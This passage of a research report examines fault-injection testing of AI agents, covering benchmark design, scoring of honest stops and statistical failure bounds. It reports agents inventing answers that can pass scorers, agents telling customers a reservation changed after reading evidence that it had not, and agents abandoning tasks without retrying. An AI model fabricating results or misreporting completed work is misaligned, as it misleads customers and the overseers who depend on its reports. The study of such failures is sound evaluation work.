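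A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 1, an honest stop is worth h, another attempt costs c, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If the agent stops after a failed attempt, trying again is the better choice when

$$q\,(1-h) > c$$

Bench2Robust deducts 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth. With that penalty, if success earns 1 and stopping earns nothing, the agent should try again whenever its chance of success is above 2%. The threshold rises to 4% if stopping earns 0.5, and to 20% if it earns 0.9. A low reward for stopping produces agents that almost never stop, while a high one produces agents that abandon tasks they could have finished. The right reward depends on how much harm an unnecessary attempt or handover does, which varies between businesses.

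The formula also leaves out fabrication. If an invented answer has even a small chance of passing the scorer and is not penalized when it fails, it has a higher expected reward than an honest stop that earns nothing. A trainer would need to penalize false claims as well as reward honest ones.

During training, the share of episodes that the agent handed over to a person rose from 23.7% before it saw impossible tasks to 33.3% afterwards. The agent may have learned to recognize impossible tasks, or it may only have given up more often in general. The final tests contained only solvable tasks, so they can't show which explanation is right. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the agent learned when to stop.

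Lv and colleagues found that agents can learn from written examples to stop, at least for the kind of failure in the examples. Nobody seems to have combined such examples with Bench2Robust's three scenarios.

### Tests in which every task has a solution

AgentNoiseBench, which supplied NoisyAgent's disturbed tests, avoids the problem by keeping every task solvable. It disturbs requests and tool results but always leaves at least one way to reach the goal.

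Because every task has a correct outcome even with disturbances, the original scoring programs still work. If an agent completes 46% of the tasks without disturbances and 32% with them, the drop reflects how it handled the disturbances, since they made no task impossible. The design also allows a fair comparison between two training methods on the same tasks.

The drawback is that AgentNoiseBench never rewards an agent for stopping. It also leaves out some faults for which stopping is often right. According to a comparison of benchmarks by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, AgentNoiseBench includes timeouts, server errors, garbled output, partial data and wrong values, but no authorization errors.

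Leaving impossible tasks out of a test can change which agent looks better. Suppose that 20 of every 100 real requests are impossible. Agent A completes 80% of the solvable requests and invents a result for each impossible one. Agent B completes 75% of the solvable requests and reports that the impossible ones can't be done. A ranks first on a test with only solvable tasks. But most businesses would choose B, because out of 100 real requests, A completes 64 to B's 60 but also gives 20 customers a false result.

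Adding impossible tasks requires a scorer that can recognize when an agent stops and honestly reports that it has no result. Kaynar and colleagues show that this is feasible by sorting runs into three outcomes. Two judge models agreed on the outcome of 94% of the runs that both graded, compared with 67% when they sorted the runs into more detailed types of behavior. Every task in RetryRealistic has an alternative route, so reporting no result is only the second-best outcome there. For a task with no route, the scorer would have to count the same report as the correct answer.

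## What training or testing with injected faults can claim to cover

A developer who has trained an agent with injected faults, and tested it with a scorer that credits honest stops, still has to decide what to tell customers. "The agent copes with tool faults" could mean that it passed one test or that it will rarely fail in use. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Here are five explicit claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

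| Claim about the agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It handled the listed faults in a test | Proof that each fault reached the agent, a reliable scorer and a result for every run |
| It handles new cases of the listed types | Many independent runs on tasks and fault details outside its training |
| It handles combinations of the listed types | Repeated tests of those combinations |
| It handles types that nobody listed | Tests on types left out of training, and an estimate of how much the list lacks |
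| It will fail at most so often in deployment | How often each kind of task and fault occurs in actual use |

Training an agent on a fault doesn't establish that it can handle that fault. ToolRL-DR, for example, was trained with duplicate tools and was no better at telling them apart afterwards. The evidence has to come from tests of the trained agent.

### What the agent had seen when it failed

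Even a plain record of test results is easy to misread. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected silent faults into τ-bench, a simulated shop and airline where an agent serves customers. In one fault, the agent asks the airline's software to change a reservation, and the software reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged.

In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight still listed, and tells the customer that the flight has changed anyway. The fault and the false statement are the same in both runs, but a developer would need different training to correct the agent's mistake in each.

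For every fault, He and colleagues defined which record would refute the faulty reply. The record has to concern the same item, be at least as authoritative as the reply, be free of the injected error, and contradict the reply when combined with information the agent already has. They kept a case only if some sequence of ordinary calls would return that record before the agent used the false information. This left 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, produced 1,191 runs with faults.

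Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis. They had already read the unchanged reservation in 17 of these runs, read it only afterwards in 27, and never read it in 57. The test therefore shows that agents often pass on a false success message, but the agent had already read evidence against the message in only a small share of these cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the message in all 30 of its runs and never saw the unchanged reservation, so these runs cannot show how it treats contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the message only once.

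Small details of the setup changed these numbers. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back, the runs with an early check fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and reliance on the false message rose from 76 runs to all 115. In another fault, the software moved a customer's return flight to an earlier date, and the agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs even though the same reply contained the outbound flight that contradicted it.

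When the agent is scored also matters. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent read the reservation too late, it no longer stood by the false claim at the end. A scorer that checks only the final message would count these runs as recoveries, although the customer had already received wrong information. He and colleagues recommend scoring separately whether the agent avoided the mistake, withdrew it later, or repaired its effects.

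Their rates come from four faults in two simulated businesses. Because the agents chose when to look, the comparison between early and late readers doesn't prove that looking earlier would have prevented the mistake.

### Runs without a result

Some runs end without a usable result, and leaving them out can make a study's findings look more precise than they are. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents in a private installation of GitLab, a platform where software teams manage code and track problems. The agents had to read files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result while the test software injected errors such as rate limits. If an agent tried to finish too early, it received either advice listing the unfinished steps or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn.

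Gupta planned 1,944 runs. Infrastructure problems interrupted 61 of them and four more had ambiguous results, so 65 outcomes (3.3%) are unknown. The main comparison matches each run with advice to a run with the neutral reminder on the same task, with the same fault. The last column shows how far the difference could move if the missing runs had all gone one way or the other:

| Model | Pairs with both results | Effect of advice on success | Range with missing runs |
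|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 of 216 | −8.3 points | −8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 of 216 | 0.0 | −3.2 to +1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 of 216 | +1.1 | −4.6 to +11.1 |

With GPT-4.1, advice won three pairs, lost one and tied 184, a net gain of two pairs in 188. Another 28 pairs lack at least one result. Depending on how the missing runs would have turned out, the result across all 216 pairs could range from a net loss of 10 to a net gain of 24. The apparent gain of one percentage point is therefore compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. This range leaves out the effect of chance on the runs that did finish, so it isn't a confidence interval.

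Advice clearly hurt GPT-4o mini. In 20 pairs, the agent with advice failed where the agent with the neutral reminder succeeded, always on tasks with a rate limit of one or five seconds. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked, and in all 20 cases the agent did so without trying again. Gupta can't tell whether that instruction or another part of the message caused the failures.

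The study also shows that a developer could honestly report very different success rates for the same runs, depending on the definition of success. On tasks without faults, GPT-4.1 with the neutral reminder produced the correct issue and report in all 32 runs with a known result (100%). Only 17 of these runs (53%) met the full requirements, because in the others the agent had skipped required reading and verification.

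### New cases of a listed fault

A developer usually wants to generalize from the tested cases to new ones of the same kind. Suppose the agent fails with the same probability p in every run, independently of the other runs. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

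By the statistical rule of three, zero failures in 300 runs support an upper bound of about 1% on an agent's failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would get through 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. The bound rises to about 1.6% with one failure and about 2.6% with three.

The bound applies only to the distribution of tasks and faults that produced the runs. AgentRobustBench, for instance, always reports a timeout with the same sentence, on the first call. A perfect score on its 199 timeout tests would support a bound of 1.5% for that sentence on the first call. To make a claim about timeouts in general, a developer would have to vary the wording, the tool and the moment of failure.

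The runs must also be independent, and runs on the same or similar tasks usually aren't. Zhou and colleagues used 199 tasks for 1,194 runtime-error tests, six per task. If an agent's success depended only on the task, these tests would contain no more information than 199 runs. Zero failures would then support an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.25% that 1,194 independent runs would support.

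Gupta tested whether chance could explain the harm that advice did to GPT-4o mini. Treating the nine tasks as independent, he found that a difference at least as large as the one observed would have a probability of about 0.016 if advice had no effect. But the tasks belong to three families of similar incidents, and when he treated each family as one unit, the probability rose to 0.25. Three units allow only eight combinations of positive and negative differences, and the two most extreme make up a quarter of them, so 0.25 is the lowest value the test could give.

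Missing runs weaken a claim of zero failures more than they do a comparison. If 10 of 300 planned runs never finish and the other 290 succeed, all 10 could be failures, and counting them that way raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 5.6%. This caution is reasonable in fault tests, since a run may be missing because the agent hung on the fault being tested.

A low failure rate per call can still mean a high failure rate per task. If each call has a 1% chance of a failure from which the agent doesn't recover, and calls fail independently, the probability of at least one such failure in 50 calls is

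$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 39.5\%$$

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli use the same formula to convert a failure rate per input into a failure rate for a whole flight.

Calls in real tasks are rarely independent, as the large-query example showed, so the formula can overestimate the share of tasks that contain a failure. Suppose all the failures occur in a tenth of the tasks, where each call has a 10% chance of failing. The average is still 1% per call, but only about 10% of tasks contain a failure.

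Testing complete tasks avoids the problem. To show by testing calls separately that a 50-call task fails at most 1% of the time, a developer would need to bound the failure rate at 0.02% per call, which takes about 14,900 calls without a failure. Running 300 complete tasks without a failure takes about the same number of calls, and the result holds even if calls within a task depend on each other.

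### Combinations of listed faults

An agent that handles each fault separately may still fail when two occur in the same task. Covering arrays can include every pair of faults in a small number of tests, but testing a pair once provides very little statistical evidence. One successful run shows that the agent can handle the pair, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 95%. A single run is more useful for finding bugs in ordinary software that behaves the same way every time.

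Language-model agents are less consistent. He et al. repeated many of their runs with the same model, task and fault. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the timing of the contradicting evidence varied, so the agent sometimes checked in time and sometimes didn't.

Eight fault types form 36 pairs if order doesn't matter and a type can occur twice. Showing that the agent fails at most 1% of the time on each pair would take about 300 failure-free runs per pair, or 10,800 runs in total. A developer could instead run 300 tests on randomly drawn pairs, but this would support a claim only about the average failure rate. An average of 1% over 36 equally common pairs would still allow the agent to fail 36% of the time on one pair.

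### Types that nobody listed

A claim about unlisted fault types requires a test like the one in which Zhou and colleagues left reward perturbations out of training. Only a little over a third of the improvement carried over in that experiment. A developer also needs to know how often unlisted types will occur. Ecologists have a method for a very similar problem, so it may be possible to estimate this without knowing what the types are.

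An ecologist who collects insects in a rain forest finds some species many times and others only once. The species found once indicate how many are still missing. If they make up a large share of the catch, the next insect has a good chance of being new. The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number. If f₁ is the number of species found exactly once among n insects, the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is approximately

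$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of random inputs to find bugs in another program. The species are the paths that an input can take through the code. After 12 hours of testing an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Because no input had crashed the library and a crash would have counted as a new path, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes this use.

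A company could estimate how often new types of tool failure will occur by treating each type as a species and using the methods for estimating unseen species. Suppose its logs contain 400 failures, and 60 of them belong to types that occurred only once. About 60/400, or 15%, of future failures will be of types that the logs don't contain. If another 30 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20% for that share.

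Böhme also uses a formula that estimates the number of unseen species from the numbers found exactly once and exactly twice. Here it gives 60²/(2 × 30), or about 60 unseen failure types. On average, each would account for one failure in 400, so adding a few to the training list would leave most of the gap in coverage.

The 15% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The logged failures are a random sample from the same process that will produce future failures. A new version of a tool or a new group of customers breaks this assumption.
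- The failures are independent. A single outage that produces 200 identical log entries makes the logs look more complete than they are.
- The logs include every kind of failure. A log of error messages yields an estimate for loud faults only.
- The analyst sorts failures into types consistently. If merging similar errors reduces the 60 single cases to 20, the estimate falls from 15% to 5%, although the software is the same.

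The estimate also applies only to the source of the sample. Böhme notes that his results hold for the inputs the fuzzer can generate. A fault injector with eight fault types will soon have produced each one many times, and the formula will then give a zero chance that the next fault is of a new type. That is correct for the injector, but it doesn't measure the chance of a new type of fault in the live service.

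### How often the agent will fail in use

A claim about deployment needs one more ingredient, the frequencies with which tasks, inputs and faults occur in actual use. The software engineer John Musa popularized the name operational profile for these frequencies. If a share wᵢ of tasks meets condition i, and the agent fails on a share fᵢ of those, its overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

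Fault injection can measure fᵢ but not wᵢ, because the tester decides how often each fault occurs.

For this reason, the average score on AgentRobustBench isn't a deployment rate. Zhou and colleagues count each of the 3,522 altered cases once. The 22 perturbation types therefore have roughly equal weight, about a third of the cases are runtime errors, and ordinary requests don't count at all. Two versions of Qwen3 have almost the same average but different strengths:

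| Model | Original tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | Runtime errors | Average of altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9% | 71.0% | 60.6% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 38.8% | 37.7% | 52.4% |

Suppose 10% of requests at one shop meet a runtime error and the rest are ordinary. The smaller model would succeed on 72.4% of requests and the larger one on 71.6%. At another shop, the services are reliable but 10% of requests involve tools with misleading names and prices. There the larger model would lead by 71.7% to 70.3%. These differences are smaller than the benchmark's margins of error, but the example shows that the fault profile can reverse a ranking. The profile also changes the failure rate, which is 28% to 30% in both shops, compared with about 47% when averaged over the altered cases.

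Gupta's overall scores have the same limitation, and he states that his equal weights are not estimates of how often incidents occur. GPT-4o mini with the neutral reminder succeeded in 65.7% of runs. Two of the six test conditions were a withdrawn permission, which made success impossible, and a server error that made almost every run fail. Without those two conditions, the score would have been close to 100%.

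With a profile and a Good–Turing estimate, a developer can even allow for faults that nobody has listed. Suppose that 5% of a shop's tasks meet a tool fault and that 15% of those faults are of unseen types. Tests support a failure rate of at most 1% without faults and at most 10% with listed faults. If the agent fails on every unseen type, its overall failure rate is

$$0.95\times 1\% + 0.05\times 0.85\times 10\% + 0.05\times 0.15\times 100\% \approx 2.1\%$$

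The unseen types contribute 0.75 points, about a third of the total, although only one task in 133 involves one. The result is approximate because the shares are estimates and two separate 95% bounds don't hold jointly with 95% confidence. It also assumes that the listed faults in the test resemble those in the service, including in how they depend on what the agent requests.

### Failure rates too low to test

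The rule of three also shows how quickly testing becomes expensive. The last column below assumes that a run takes one minute and that 100 runs take place at once:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 3 weeks |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 57 years |

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors, where the requirement can be a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

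They also considered whether engineers could fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. A developer who retrains an agent after each failure would face the same problem, and the old test results wouldn't strictly apply to the retrained agent.

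Other specialists also doubt that testing can establish very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical requirements. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing even for its highest safety level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

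Most agents are far from such rates, so this limit matters mainly for rare, serious actions. At a rate of one in a million, a company that handles a million tasks a day would still wrongly delete about one record a day. Three weeks of parallel testing could in principle support a claim of that rate, but the scorer would have to be very reliable. If it missed a fifth of all failures, every upper bound would rise by a quarter. The simulated faults would also have to match the real ones very closely, since a single unlisted type affecting one task in 100,000 could cause ten times the allowed number of failures.

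### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claim about tool faults only if the developer states how the test worked. For the shop's agent, a defensible report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault list and its source | Eight types, from three months of tool logs and the providers' documentation |
| Injection rule | One fault per task, on a random call; half of the faults last until the task ends |
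| Dependence on task content | Timeouts affect only queries above a row limit; the other types ignore content |
| Unseen types | Stale values and partial lists, both absent from training: 35 failures in 100 separate tests |
| Definition of success | Correct final records and no false statement to the customer at any point |
| Sample size and missing runs | 600 different tasks, one run each; 9 failures and 4 runs without a result |
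| Interval | A failure rate of at most 3.4% with 95% confidence, counting missing runs as failures |
| Frequency in use | Unknown, so the rate applies only to this mix of tasks and faults |

For silent faults, the report should also give the number of runs in which the agent saw contradicting information before using the false result. Without this number, a reader can't tell whether the agent needs to check more often or give more weight to what its checks show.

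Published studies include many of these items. Gupta, for example, reports every missing run and how it could affect the results. However, his code and complete records aren't public, and no person has checked the automatic labels.
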